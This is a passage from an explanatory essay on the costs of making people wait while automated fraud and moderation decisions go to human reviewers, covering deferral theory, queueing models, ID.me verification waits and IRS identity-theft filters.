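# The harm of waiting for human review of automated decisions

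## What happens to a person whose case waits for a human

Many organisations let software settle routine cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. Banks do this with payments that may be fraudulent, welfare agencies with claims that do not match their records, police with possible matches to a suspect, and social media companies with posts that may break their rules. Software is fast but makes mistakes. People tend to do better on hard cases, but there are few of them to review cases. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's own figures for spring 2023, when it had about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month, or four million per reviewer.

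A case sent to a human reviewer often has to wait. In the meantime, someone cannot get their money, a benefit goes unpaid, a suspect is held in a cell, or a threatening post stays online.

### One payment, from score to decision

Suppose a shop in Brazil pays an assistant her salary of 3,000 reais at 5 p.m. on a Friday. The shop uses Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, which settles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. The assistant has just changed banks, so the money is going to a week-old account. She is invented, but the rules that apply to her are the ones *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds into a simulator of Pix.

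Before the transfer leaves, the shop's bank looks up the receiving account in a central directory. The directory returns the account's type and age, the number of payments it has received recently, and any fraud markers that other banks have registered. A model combines these with the shop's own payment history into a fraud score. A new account with almost no history looks like a "mule" account, which fraudsters use to pass along stolen money, so the score is high but not conclusive. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) describes the usual bank process, in which business and fraud rules are then applied to the score. The bank can let the payment through, refuse it, or raise an alert.

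Raising the alert is a *deferral*, meaning the automated system passes the case to a human reviewer instead of settling it. From then on, when the salary arrives depends on how quickly people act. According to Shen and Kurshan, most alerts go first to the customer's phone. If the customer does not answer, the alert goes to a fraud specialist, who searches the bank's records and outside data and may contact the account's owner. The bank drops alerts that the team has no time for, or sometimes puts them in a backlog.

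The *interim state* is the person's situation while the case waits. Here, the salary has neither arrived nor bounced. Under Brazilian rules, the paying bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and the payment settles by default if nobody has decided by then. So at half past five the money goes to the receiving bank, which may block a suspicious credit for up to 72 hours. Suppose it does. The assistant now has a salary she cannot spend, and her rent is due on Saturday. On Monday afternoon an analyst calls the shop, learns that the payment is wages, and lifts the block.

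The flag on her salary was a *false positive*, a legitimate case wrongly flagged. A *false negative* is a harmful case wrongly passed, such as a transfer that the model scores as normal although a swindler talked a pensioner into making it. The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed cases in which the human reverses the automated finding. If analysts release 80 of every 100 payments that the software flagged, the overturn rate is 80%.

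High overturn rates are to be expected when the harm is rare. Zeimarani and colleagues report that about 56 Pix transactions in a million end in a fraud complaint that the banks accept. A model that caught all 56 and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand legitimate payments would still raise about eighteen false alarms for each true one, and perfect reviewers would overturn about 95% of its flags. The real ratio would be somewhat less lopsided because victims do not report every fraud. *ARMS (2020)*, a paper on managing the rules in fraud systems, describes manual reviews as expensive, prone to human error and a source of needless friction for legitimate customers.

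### Hold, release and the harm that builds up

A case waiting for review can be in one of two basic states. A *hold* blocks the action in the meantime, as when the bank held the salary. A *release* lets it go ahead, as when a reported post stays visible. Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation includes both. Software keeps or removes each post when it arrives, and that choice stands until a reviewer reverses it. The loss grows for as long as a harmful post stays up or a harmless one stays down.

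The *cost of delay* is the harm that builds up between deferral and decision, as distinct from the harm of a wrong decision. For the assistant it might be a late fee on the rent and interest on money borrowed for the weekend. The *harm rate* is the cost of delay per unit of time for one case. Call it *h*, and let *W* be the length of the wait. If the rate is constant, then

cost of delay = *h* × *W*.

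At an invented rate of 40 reais a day, three days cost the assistant 120 reais.

The rate of harm often changes a lot during a wait, and the total harm is then the sum of that rate over the whole wait. A rent deadline, for example, makes the harm jump on a particular day. The harm from a held salary starts small and keeps growing. When a fraudulent instant payment is released, most of the damage may be over before a reviewer opens the case, and a further day in the queue adds little. Zeimarani and colleagues retell a case from the central bank's training material in which mule accounts forwarded the victims' money two to four minutes after it arrived, and the ring moved 863,000 reais through four transfers in under five hours. The paying bank cannot reverse a settled transfer. The official recovery mechanism, which blocks whatever balance is still in the receiving account, returned only 9%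 of the value in accepted complaints in 2025.

Who bears the wait depends on the interim state and on whether the suspicion was right.

| | The case is legitimate | The case is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | The person flagged goes without: the assistant cannot pay her rent | The wrongdoer waits, and the intended victim keeps the money |
| **Release** | Nobody loses much by the wait | Third parties bear it: the victim of the fraud, the target of the post |

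While a case waits for review, a hold can harm the person flagged, and a release can harm third parties. The organisation that chooses between them is usually in neither group. A hold can also affect people who weren't flagged. The assistant's landlord and children wait along with her, and freezing a real fraudster's account may also freeze the household's food money. The interim state can also change during the wait. On Pix, a hold becomes a release after the 30-minute limit, and the risk of waiting then passes from the people making and expecting the payment to whoever would lose money to the fraud.

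### Wrong, late, or both

A wrong decision does harm even when it comes at once. If the bank had automatically refused the salary at five o'clock, the shop and the assistant would still have had to arrange the payment again. Zeimarani and colleagues put the harm of refusing a legitimate payment at 50 reais plus 2% of the amount, which they register as an assumption. That is 110 reais for this salary.

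The assistant got the right decision, but late. The late decision cost her 120 reais, slightly more than the instant mistake would have, but her case would count as a success in any accuracy statistic.

A late wrong decision costs both amounts. If the analyst mistakes the wages for fraud on Monday and sends them back, the total is 230 reais. Simple addition may even understate the harm, because waiting can close off remedies that a quick refusal leaves open. If the payment had been refused on Friday afternoon, the shop could have paid her in cash that evening. During a block, neither of them has the money, and a careful employer will hesitate to pay twice.

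### A fixed price for asking a human

The theory of when a machine should hand over to a person began with machines that read print. C. K. Chow of IBM was interested in when such a machine should decline to name a character and send it for "rescan or manual inspection". The best rule, which Chow (1970) set out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, compares two costs. Let *m* be the probability that the machine's best guess is right, and let *c*, *r* and *e* be the costs of a correct answer, a rejection and an error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option (2021)*, a survey of the field, gives the usual ordering: a correct answer costs least, an error most, and a rejection something in between. Deciding automatically then costs *mc* + (1 − *m*)*e* on average. Rejecting costs *r*. The machine should therefore reject whenever

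1 − *m* > *t*, where *t* = (*r* − *c*) / (*e* − *c*).

If a correct answer carries no penalty and an error carries a penalty of 1, the threshold *t* equals the penalty for a referral. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification (2020)* works through the case of two possible answers and a referral penalty of 0.2, where the machine decides only when the probability of a "yes" is above 0.8 or below 0.2. It would approve a payment with a 5% chance of being fraud, refuse one with a 95% chance, and send one with a 40% chance to an analyst. If the referral penalty is more than half the error penalty, the machine never refers anything, because the more likely of two answers is right at least half the time.

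Chow was clear that rejection has a drawback: along with the errors it prevents, it turns some answers that would have been correct into rejects. The assistant's salary is one of these. But the drawback enters the calculation at a flat rate. The total risk to minimise is

error rate + *t* × reject rate,

so the thousandth reject of the day costs the same as the first, and a reject that a clerk clears in a minute costs the same as one that sits for a month. Time does not appear, and neither does the chance that the clerk gets it wrong. For print this was a reasonable simplification, since a smudged letter loses nothing by waiting.

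The flat rate can work for people too, but only if the wait does not depend on how many cases the bank refers and everyone in the queue loses at about the same rate. A bank that knows its reviews take three days, at 40 reais a day, could then add 120 reais to the cost of a referral and apply Chow's rule as before. The first condition fails when reviewers are busy, because each new referral lengthens the wait for others. The second fails when one person's wages and another's concert ticket are held for the same analyst, because the two people lose at different rates.

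### Learning to defer

Later work accounted for the clerk's mistakes. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, in which a model either predicts or passes the case to a human decision-maker. Training minimises the sum of the model's errors on the cases it predicts and the human's errors on the cases it passes on, plus an optional constant penalty for each deferral. They proved that the older approach is a special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every example.

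Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma, is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind, and works with a doctor who is even worse at it. Chow's rule would send those patients to the doctor because the model's confidence is low, while learning to defer would have the model decide anyway. In the same example, the doctor can run extra tests on referred patients, but the formula does not count the weeks a patient might wait for them. The paper's fairness measure also leaves out waiting. It compares rates of false positives and false negatives between groups, so it would not show that a group whose cases went to the human more often also waited more often.

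Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the approach a firmer mathematical basis. They train a classifier, which gives an answer, and a "rejector", which decides whether to use the classifier or the expert. When only errors count, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. Suppose the software is 85% sure that a payment is wages, and analysts are right about 90% of payments like it. The rule sends the payment to an analyst even if the answer will take five days, because it doesn't account for waiting time.

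Mozannar and Sontag allow an extra cost for consulting the expert, which may differ from case to case. Chow uses a single cost for all cases, while theirs could be higher for a case about wages than for one about a concert ticket. But their cost depends only on the features of the case, not on the number of people already in the queue, so it cannot rise as the queue grows.

Lykouris and Weng make much the same complaint about the classical framework, which assumes that the human answers immediately and at a fixed cost. They add that the field had neglected the limits of human capacity. Newer models include a queue between the software and the expert. For instance, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) count a separate cost for every round that a query waits in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*.

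### The claim and its opposite

This section tests the claim that waiting for human review harms the person whose case is deferred, or a third party if the action goes ahead in the meantime. If that is right, referring a case to a human can do harm even when it looks careful, and an organisation that counts only its errors and its reviewers' wages will refer too many cases because it leaves out the harm to others.

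The opposing view is that a pause protects people. Some actions cannot be undone, and a human who reviews them first can catch a mistake, hear an explanation and take responsibility for the result. On this view, the risk of going a few days without a salary is worth accepting because everyone shares the protection. Sometimes the hold protects the person who was flagged, as when a thief has taken over a customer's account and is trying to empty it.

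## How a review queue grows, and who is served first

Whether a pause protects people or hurts them depends a good deal on its length. When reviewers are busy, a case spends most of the pause waiting behind other people's cases and only a small part of it being reviewed.

### From arrivals to waiting time

*Little's law* links the number of open cases to the time each one takes:

*L* = λ*W*.

Here λ is the average number of cases that arrive per unit of time, *W* is the average time from deferral to decision, and *L* is the average number of open cases, whether waiting or under review. If a bank refers 200 payments a day to its analysts and each takes three days to settle, the bank has 600 open cases on an average day. If each open case costs someone 40 reais a day, as the assistant's held salary did, together these people lose 24,000 reais a day.

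The law comes from counting the same waiting in two ways. Six hundred open cases add up to 600 case-days of waiting every day. The 200 new cases that arrive each day will spend three days each in the system, which is also 600 case-days. Over a long period the two counts must agree, as long as the backlog doesn't keep growing. This holds for any number of reviewers and any order of service.

*W* depends on how fast cases arrive compared with how fast reviewers work. The simplest model is the *M/M/1 queue*, in which a single reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, at an average rate λ. Review times also vary at random, with an average of 1/μ, so μ is the number of cases the reviewer can finish per unit of time. The two Ms stand for "memoryless" (or "Markovian"), which for reviews means that the expected time left is always 1/μ, however long the review has already taken.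 *Utilisation*, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of the reviewer's capacity that arriving cases take up.

A new case finds *L* others ahead of it on average. Each needs 1/μ of the reviewer's time, and so does the new case, so

*W* = (*L* + 1)/μ.

Substituting λ*W* for *L* and solving gives

*W* = 1/(μ − λ).

The wait therefore depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. *W* is 1/(1 − ρ) times the average review time. The table below is for a reviewer who averages six minutes per case, or ten cases an hour.

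| Utilisation ρ | Cases arriving per hour | Average time *W*, in review-times | *W* on the clock | Average open cases *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 5 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 20 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 100 | 10 hours | 99 |

Going from five arrivals an hour to eight adds 18 minutes to the average wait. Going from 9.5 to 9.9, a rise of about 4%, adds eight hours. At ten an hour, the average wait has no limit. At 9.5 an hour, the reviewer is idle for 5% of the day. That idle time keeps the average wait down to two hours, although a manager might reasonably see it as room for a little more work.

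### What one more referral does to everyone else

The number of open cases is also the amount of waiting that builds up per unit of time. In the M/M/1 queue it is *L* = λ/(μ − λ). If the arrival rate rises slightly, each extra case adds

d*L*/dλ = μ/(μ − λ)²

to the total waiting. The extra case's own time in the system is 1/(μ − λ), so the total is 1/(1 − ρ) times as large as its own. At ρ = 0.95, its own time is 20 review-times and the total added is 400. Other people bear the remaining 380. That part is the *congestion cost*, the extra waiting that one more deferred case imposes on the other cases in the queue. In symbols it is λ/(μ − λ)².

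Take the reviewer who can finish ten cases an hour and receives 9.5. The bank makes its fraud model slightly more cautious, and one more case arrives every ten hours, so the rate is now 9.6. The average time goes from two hours to two and a half, and the number of open cases from 19 to 24. Over ten hours, five more open cases mean 50 more hours of waiting, all because of one referral that itself took two and a half hours. (The formula gives 40 hours, because it applies to very small increases and the cost climbs as the queue fills.)

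If the bank bases Chow's fixed penalty for a rejection on how long the referred customer waits, the penalty includes only half of the waiting that the referral causes at ρ = 0.5, and a twentieth at ρ = 0.95. Some systems therefore defer fewer cases when the queue is long.

### Where real queues differ from the model

Most organisations have more than one reviewer. When several share a queue, waits are much shorter, because a case waits only if all of them are busy. For twenty reviewers at 95% utilisation, the same assumptions about arrivals and review times give an average of 1.8 review-times, instead of the 20 for a single reviewer. The average still rises steeply, but the rise starts at a higher utilisation, and at 99% the average is 5.7.

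The wait also depends on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly six minutes, the time spent waiting for the reviewer to become free would halve. A few reviews that take hours lengthen the wait, because they delay everyone behind them.

Steady arrivals are probably the least realistic assumption. Suppose a team can finish 100 cases a day and receives 95, and then an agency sends an extra 500 at once. The team can finish only five more cases a day than it receives, so it needs 100 days to clear the backlog. Someone whose case arrives just after the batch waits about five days, and someone whose case arrives two months later still waits about two days.

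Some people also give up before the reviewer reaches them, though the model assumes that everyone stays. Their leaving shortens the queue and makes the average wait look better, but they may be worse off than anyone who stayed.

Facebook decided that formulas were not enough for its own moderation queues. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that replays the company's past cases, with each reviewer's working hours, languages and skills. Cases can move between queues, and reviewers can skip them or reopen them later. One test simulated giving reviewers in Texas an additional queue. Their work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653, out of 1,660 available, which raised utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from arrival to decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343, so 3% more work made the wait seven times as long. The M/M/1 formula gives roughly an eightfold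 rise for the same change, which is close for such a crude model. The working hours in this test are historical, but the waits are simulated.

### Five hours for a video call

ID.me, an American company that checks identities online, had a review queue that grew and shrank quickly. During the pandemic, at least 25 state agencies paid it to verify people who claimed unemployment benefits. Its software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. ID.me (2022) said in a letter to Congress that 85 to 90% of users finish this way, usually in minutes. The other 10 to 15% go to a video call with an employee, whom the company calls a Trusted Referee. States typically held a suspicious claim until the person passed.

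The company later gave Congress its average waits for these calls. They appear, state by state, in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Average Wait Time (in Minutes) for Users Entering ID.me's Supervised Remote Pathway*. Here are three of the states:

| Average wait, in minutes | Jan 2021 | Feb 2021 | Apr 2021 | Jun 2021 | Jul 2021 | Jan 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 252 | 48 | 281 | 37 | 3 | 120 |
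| North Dakota | 174 | 40 | 575 | 29 | 3 | 89 |
| Texas | 176 | 39 | 253 | 32 | 3 | 99 |

In theory, a queue near its capacity should have swings this large. Waits also tend to rise and fall together across states. *EDD Identity Firm Slapped by Congress* (Buckley, 2022) reports that California locked out 1.4 million claimants overnight on New Year's Eve 2020 and required them to verify through ID.me. In January the average wait rose in California, Texas, Florida and Idaho. If the states shared the same referees, California's decision would have added to congestion nationally and made unemployed Texans wait longer. The letter to Congress supports this explanation because it describes ID.me's support teams as serving all of its users. But waits may also have risen because other states sent backlogs of their own that month.

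A wait can fall because fewer people arrive or because the company hires more staff. The average wait doesn't show which happened, since *W* depends only on the difference between μ and λ. The Colorado Sun (2021) reported in May that both had changed. The company had hired 100 more people in recent weeks and had mostly worked through its larger customers, such as California. The wait in Colorado had fallen by 60%, from more than five hours to about two.

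The number of finished calls doesn't show how much waiting there was either. *MA DUA Public Records Request Response Memo* (Schwartzberg, 2021) gives the company's monthly figures for Massachusetts. Referees verified 622 people from the state in April 2021 and 660 in July. The average wait in the congressional table was 248 minutes in April and 3 in July. Multiplying the number of people verified by the average wait gives about 2,570 hours of waiting in April and 33 in July. By Little's law, between three and four of these Massachusetts claimants were in the queue on average in April, and usually none were in July.

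Even these figures leave out much of the delay, because the company starts counting only when a person has uploaded every document and stops when a referee answers. Melinda Jordan of Colorado told The Colorado Sun that she had spent months calling support and filing tickets. Two days after she was verified, she received eight weeks of benefits at once. The figures also exclude people who never reach a referee. In the first days after California launched the service, referees verified 6,035 people by video, while 36,209 neither passed nor spoke to a referee, according to *New ID Verification tool helping Californians seeking unemployment benefits*, a notice from the state's emergency services office. Some were presumably fraudsters. Others had abandoned the process or run out of time, on a Monday when the hold time at one point exceeded an hour.

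A monthly average also hides variation by time of day. CBS News reported waits of six hours in the evening and two in the morning. At a meeting in April 2021, ID.me told the Internal Revenue Service, which was considering a contract with it, that its wait was "about 2 hours as of today". Congressional investigators called this inaccurate in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), because the average wait that month was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states with figures. Two hours may have been right for that day, or for its morning, but it was a poor guide to what a claimant could expect that month.

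The investigators also pointed to New Jersey, where the average wait in April was six minutes, and credited the option to verify in person with another company. That option may well have helped, but the company's table lists one minute for Mississippi in the same month, so short waits could have other causes.

According to Insurance Journal, ID.me said it regretted the long waits but called them "short-lived and temporary and caused by historic fraud". Each peak passed within months, but there were at least three in thirteen months: January 2021, April 2021 and January 2022. The company's chief executive, Blake Hall, blamed the states. In Denver7's *Some Coloradans see long wait times for issues with ID verification process*, he argued that the company could handle new claims but not hundreds of thousands or millions of old ones arriving at once. Both explanations fit the theory, since a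 batch that large would overwhelm almost any team.

Notes on the Crises' *ID.ME Says There Has Been Massive Unemployment Benefits Fraud* includes a statement in which Hall also defended the waits as a choice, saying that states preferred longer waits for a short period to paying organised criminals. This argument for a hold, covered in the previous section, depends on how much fraud there was. Hall put the losses at more than $400 billion. The congressional investigators found no support for this figure, which was nearly ten times the Labor Department inspector general's estimate of potential fraud and nearly three times the inspector general's estimate of all potentially improper payments. Many of the people who waited were legitimate. Colorado's unemployment office said that 98% of those who had their documents in order and had to wait for a human passed.

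### Which case to open first

A claimant's wait at ID.me depended on more than when they joined the queue. The Colorado Sun reported that one person gave up after five hours, started again from another location and got through within minutes. Another complained on Twitter, heard from the company's social media staff, and had the money within the week. Someone who stepped away and used the "Save and Return Later" button lost their place. In effect, the service favoured people who could sit at a computer all day or complain publicly, who were not necessarily the people the wait hurt most.

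A better order would take account of the harm. Suppose an analyst arrives in the morning and finds three held payments:

| Held payment | Harm rate *h*, reais per hour | Review time, hours | *h* × review speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Factory invoice | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Concert ticket | 2 | ½ | 4 |

The cheapest order is wages, invoice, ticket, which costs 10 + 60 + 9 = 79 reais. Starting with the invoice, which has the highest harm rate, and then taking the wages and the ticket costs 45 + 40 + 9 = 94 reais, because the wages wait three hours for a review that takes one. Starting with the ticket, which is the quickest to review, and then taking the wages and the invoice costs 83.50 reais.

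Under the *cμ rule*, reviewers first take the case with the highest harm rate times review speed. In queueing theory *c* is the holding cost, written *h* here, and μ is one divided by the case's average review time. Two neighbouring cases, A and B, with harm rates *h*₁ and *h*₂ and review times *t*₁ and *t*₂, show why the rule works. If A goes first, B waits an extra *t*₁, which adds *h*₂*t*₁ of harm. If B goes first, A waits an extra *t*₂, which adds *h*₁*t*₂. A should therefore go first when *h*₂*t*₁ is less than *h*₁*t*₂, which is the same as *h*₁/*t*₁ being greater than *h*₂/*t*₂. Any order that breaks the rule contains a neighbouring pair that the analyst could swap to reduce the total harm.

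The rule depends on accurate harm rates. A bank that ranks cases by the amount of money at stake, or by the customer's value to the bank, will open the invoice first. Neither calculation includes the assistant's landlord. The rule also minimises total harm without regard to how that harm is distributed, which becomes a serious problem for people at the bottom of the ranking.

When harm speeds up during the wait, the generalised cμ rule replaces the fixed *h* with *C*′(*t*), where *C*(*t*) is the total harm from a case after it has waited for a time *t*. *C*′(*t*) is the current rate of harm, so a case moves up the order as it gets older. Suppose the harm rate of a held salary grows by 10 reais an hour for every day it waits, and that of a held refund by 1. If the reviews take equally long, a refund that has waited 30 days is reviewed before a salary that has waited two.

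The classical theory shows that this rule is close to the best possible when the reviewer is busy almost all the time and harm accelerates with waiting in a known way. Until recently, much of that theory rested on an incomplete proof. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) gave what they call the first rigorous proof for the version organisations can use in practice, which ranks cases by how long they have waited so far.

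### When the software misjudges the case

In practice, nobody knows a case's harm rate until a reviewer has looked at it, so a moderation team, for example, relies on a model to sort its queue of posts. Lee and colleagues asked what happens to the generalised rule when the model sorts some posts wrongly.

The harm a post does while it waits depends on what the post really is, so the naive rule, which treats the model's label as the truth, goes wrong when the label is wrong. A threat that the model labels harmless waits in the low-priority pile, where it keeps doing the harm of a threat. A harmless post that the model labels a threat takes up the reviewer's time and delays the review of real threats.

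Lee and colleagues' correction, the Pcμ rule, gives each pile the average harm rate of the posts actually in it. Suppose harmful posts have a weight of 10 and harmless ones a weight of 1. If 60% of the posts labelled "harmful" are harmful, that pile has a weight of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. If 10% of the posts labelled "harmless" are harmful, that pile has a weight of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If harm rates grow in proportion to the wait and review speeds are equal, a post in the "harmless" pile waits ten times as long as one in the "harmful" pile under the naive rule, and about 3.4 times as long with the correction. The rule adjusts average review times in the same way. Lee and colleagues proved that, as the reviewer's utilisation approaches 100%, no other way of ordering the cases does better with the same model.

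They tested the rule in simulation, on real comments from news sites that mention one of five demographic groups. A language model labelled each comment as toxic or not, and the reviewer's workload was close to capacity. They compared the rules with an "oracle" that knows the true class of every comment. The gap in weighted harm between the corrected rule and the oracle was about 30% smaller than the gap for the naive rule. The corrected rule also beat a scheduler that they trained by reinforcement learning, after trying 672 configurations of it. The researchers chose the harm weights and review speeds themselves, so the 30% figure could be quite different in other settings.

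Their finding about accuracy may matter more to an organisation buying a model. They trained 500 versions of the classifier and calculated the lowest possible waiting cost for each. Among versions with an accuracy between 80% and 85%, that cost varied by as much as 15 to 20%, and some less accurate versions did better than more accurate ones. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the waiting cost depends heavily on which cases the model confuses.

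The correction needs a reliable estimate of how often the model confuses one class with another. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate can be biased if it comes mostly from cases humans have already reviewed, and can go out of date when the news changes or when people deliberately flood the system. The queue is also likely to be longest at those times.

### When nobody knows how the harm will grow

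All these rules assume that the harm of waiting changes over time in a known way. Makhijani and colleagues had already objected that this is untrue of a social network, where the harm depends on how many people see a post. A post can reach millions of people or disappear within the hour, and its views do not rise smoothly.

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show what goes wrong. One text post and one video arrive in every period, and the reviewer can check only one post per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm per period for five periods, or 10 in all. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then do no more harm, while the other half go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods. Nobody can tell at the start which videos will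 go viral.

The cμ rule picks the video, because 3 is more than 2. A rival rule, based on the total harm still to come, also picks the video, because the video's expected total is 15. Both rules therefore assign every review to new videos, half of which would have faded anyway, and text posts are never reviewed. The average harm is 10 units per period.

It is better to let each new video run for one period before choosing what to review. If the video goes viral, the reviewer checks it. Otherwise, the reviewer checks the latest text post. Every video now does 3 units of harm, and half of the text posts do their full 10, so the average harm is 3 + 5 = 8 units.

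Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a general rule by assigning a value to a reviewer's time. They rank each case by the harm it will do in this period plus the harm expected later, but the later harm can never count for more than the value of the time needed to review the case at that point. In the example that value is 10, because a reviewer could always use the time to prevent 10 units of harm from a new text post. A new text post then scores 2 + 8 = 10. A new video scores 3 + ½ × 10 = 8, because if it does go viral the reviewer can still review it next period. A video that has just gone viral scores 6 + 10 = 16 and goes to the front of the queue.

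The researchers, some of whom work at Meta, tested a simplified version on the daily view counts of about 14,000 real YouTube videos, with invented probabilities that each video broke the rules. It led to at least 3.6% fewer views of rule-breaking videos than the review rules that platforms use now. It could match the results of two of those review rules with 11 to 20% fewer reviewer-hours. The gain was smaller on artificial data that imitated online advertisements.

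Deliberate waiting makes sense here because a new post stays up until it is reviewed and may turn out to do little harm. The measure counts only views of rule-breaking posts, so it leaves out people whose harmless posts the platform has taken down in the meantime. When a salary is held, reviewers usually learn nothing by waiting a day to see how much harm the delay does.

### The people at the back

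Ranking cases moves waiting from some people to others, but it does not reduce the total if all reviews take about equally long. In the earlier example of a single reviewer at 95% utilisation, everyone waits 20 review-times on average and 19 cases are open. Suppose urgent cases fill 80% of the reviewer's capacity and ordinary ones fill 15%, and the reviewer sets aside an ordinary case whenever an urgent one comes in. Ordinary cases then never delay urgent ones, so urgent cases take 5 review-times on average, and four are open at a time. The other 15 open cases are ordinary. These arrive at a rate of 0.15 per review-time, so by Little's law they take 15/0.15 = 100 review-times on average.

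If urgent cases grow until they fill all of the reviewer's time, ordinary cases wait indefinitely, which queueing theorists call starvation. Under the plain cμ rule, a low-ranked case never gains priority, however long it waits. Someone with a valid claim to the money may keep being passed over because they lose slightly less each day than each new arrival.

Makhijani and colleagues describe the same danger at Facebook, where a queue can starve if its reviewers are also qualified to work on a more important one. They tried two remedies in the simulator. The first adds a term for time spent waiting to each case's score:

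score = probability of escalation + α × (a quantity that grows with the wait).

With a larger α, fewer cases exceed the company's time limit, but likely escalations take longer. The other remedy reserves a share of the reviewers' time for each group of queues. A test on 51 queues compared a strict ranking with a split that guaranteed 40% of reviews to a lower-priority group. The strict ranking prevented more harm for the effort when reviewers were scarce, but the split did better when there were more of them. Some platforms also keep a separate queue for certain users, as Meta does with cross-check, its extra layer of review for posts by prominent accounts.

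The generalised rule gives some protection to cases that have waited a long time, because a case whose harm keeps accelerating will eventually outrank any new case. This works only if the organisation models the harm as accelerating. If it assumes that a held refund costs the customer the same small amount every day, the refund's priority never rises.

None of these remedies helps everyone if more cases arrive than reviewers can finish. Gocmen and colleagues treat this as the normal state of content moderation, and in their simulations reviewers can get to only 1 to 20% of the posts in the queue. Giving weight to waiting time then changes which cases go unreviewed, but not how many. An unreviewed post stops doing harm once people stop looking at it, but an unreviewed hold on someone's money does harm for as long as it lasts. Such holds need more reviewers, fewer referrals or a deadline after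 which they lapse, like the 30 minutes a paying bank has on Pix.

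## Frozen accounts, held payments and delayed refunds

Banks and tax agencies tend to hold suspicious payments before investigating them, because they rarely get the money back once a thief has it. Many of the people affected have done nothing wrong.

### From score to release

Tax agencies screen returns before they pay refunds, much as the bank in Brazil scored the assistant's salary. When a filter stops the money, the bank or agency usually checks its own records first for a reason to release it, and the customer or taxpayer only has to wait. It then asks them to prove their identity or confirm the payment, and an employee investigates if doubt remains.

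How long this takes depends partly on whether the person knows the reason for the hold and can do anything about it.

| Hold | What the person learns | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| US tax refund, suspected identity theft | One letter asks them to prove who they are | The filer, by proving it, or the tax agency, from its own records |
| US tax refund, doubtful income figures | Often only that the return is "still being processed" | The agency, by checking employers' records, or the filer, with documents |
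| Single bank payment | A text or call asks whether the payment is theirs | Often the customer, by saying yes |
| Whole bank account | Sometimes nothing | The bank's investigators |

Some of the secrecy is useful because a thief who learns what triggered the filter can avoid it next time. But an honest customer who doesn't know the reason can't send the document that would clear it up, so an employee spends more time on the case than necessary.

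### The US tax agency's identity filters

A thief with someone's name and Social Security number can file a tax return as that person and collect the refund. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) screens returns for this fraud before it pays. It used 76 identity filters in the 2025 filing season, according to *IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

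When a filter selects a return, the IRS generally holds the refund and tries to confirm the filer's identity from data it already has. If this succeeds, as it did for 955,000 returns between January 2024 and November 2025, the filer may never hear about the check. Otherwise the IRS sends a letter, and the filer has to prove their identity and confirm the details of the return online, by telephone, at a tax office or by mail. For the 2023 and 2024 seasons, the IRS took 13 days on average to process a return after the filer had done this. The full wait was longer, but TIGTA did not measure how long filers took to reach that point.

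In 2024 the IRS's identity theft filters selected 4.4 million tax returns, which claimed $42.5 billion in refunds. By late December the IRS had confirmed 185,000 of them as identity theft and counted $4.2 billion in refunds as protected. About 2.4 million of the selected returns were legitimate, or about thirteen for every confirmed theft.

That leaves roughly 1.8 million returns in neither group. Some were still under review. For others, presumably nobody answered the letter, as one would expect if a thief had filed the return. The share of theft among the selected returns could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if none of the 1.8 million were thefts, to about 45%, if all of them were.

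The 2.4 million legitimate returns the filters selected were only 1.4% of all returns that year. The filters have also become slightly more accurate. In the 2024 processing year, 52% of the returns they selected were legitimate, down from an average of 59% from 2018 to 2022.

When the IRS expanded its filters to catch more fraud, it also selected many more legitimate returns. Until 2024, some of the filters skipped returns with a certain feature, which TIGTA blacked out in the public version of its audit. The IRS saw more fraud among these returns and ended the exemption. Selections rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. The increase included about 71,000 returns that the IRS had not found to be legitimate and about 114,000 that it had, so 62% of the added selections were legitimate. A higher share of legitimate returns among added selections is typical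 when a filter already catches the obvious cases, because the remaining ones are harder to tell apart from honest returns.

Getting data earlier could shorten some holds without extra staff. For example, the filing season opens in January, but pension payers have until 31 March to tell the IRS what they paid. In 2024, 20 million returns reported pension income, and the IRS did not yet have the payer's form for 15 million of them when they came in. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) recommended that the IRS ask for an earlier deadline, and the IRS agreed. TIGTA wanted to catch more fraud before refunds go out, but earlier forms should also help the IRS clear honest returns without contacting anyone.

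### A letter and a telephone line

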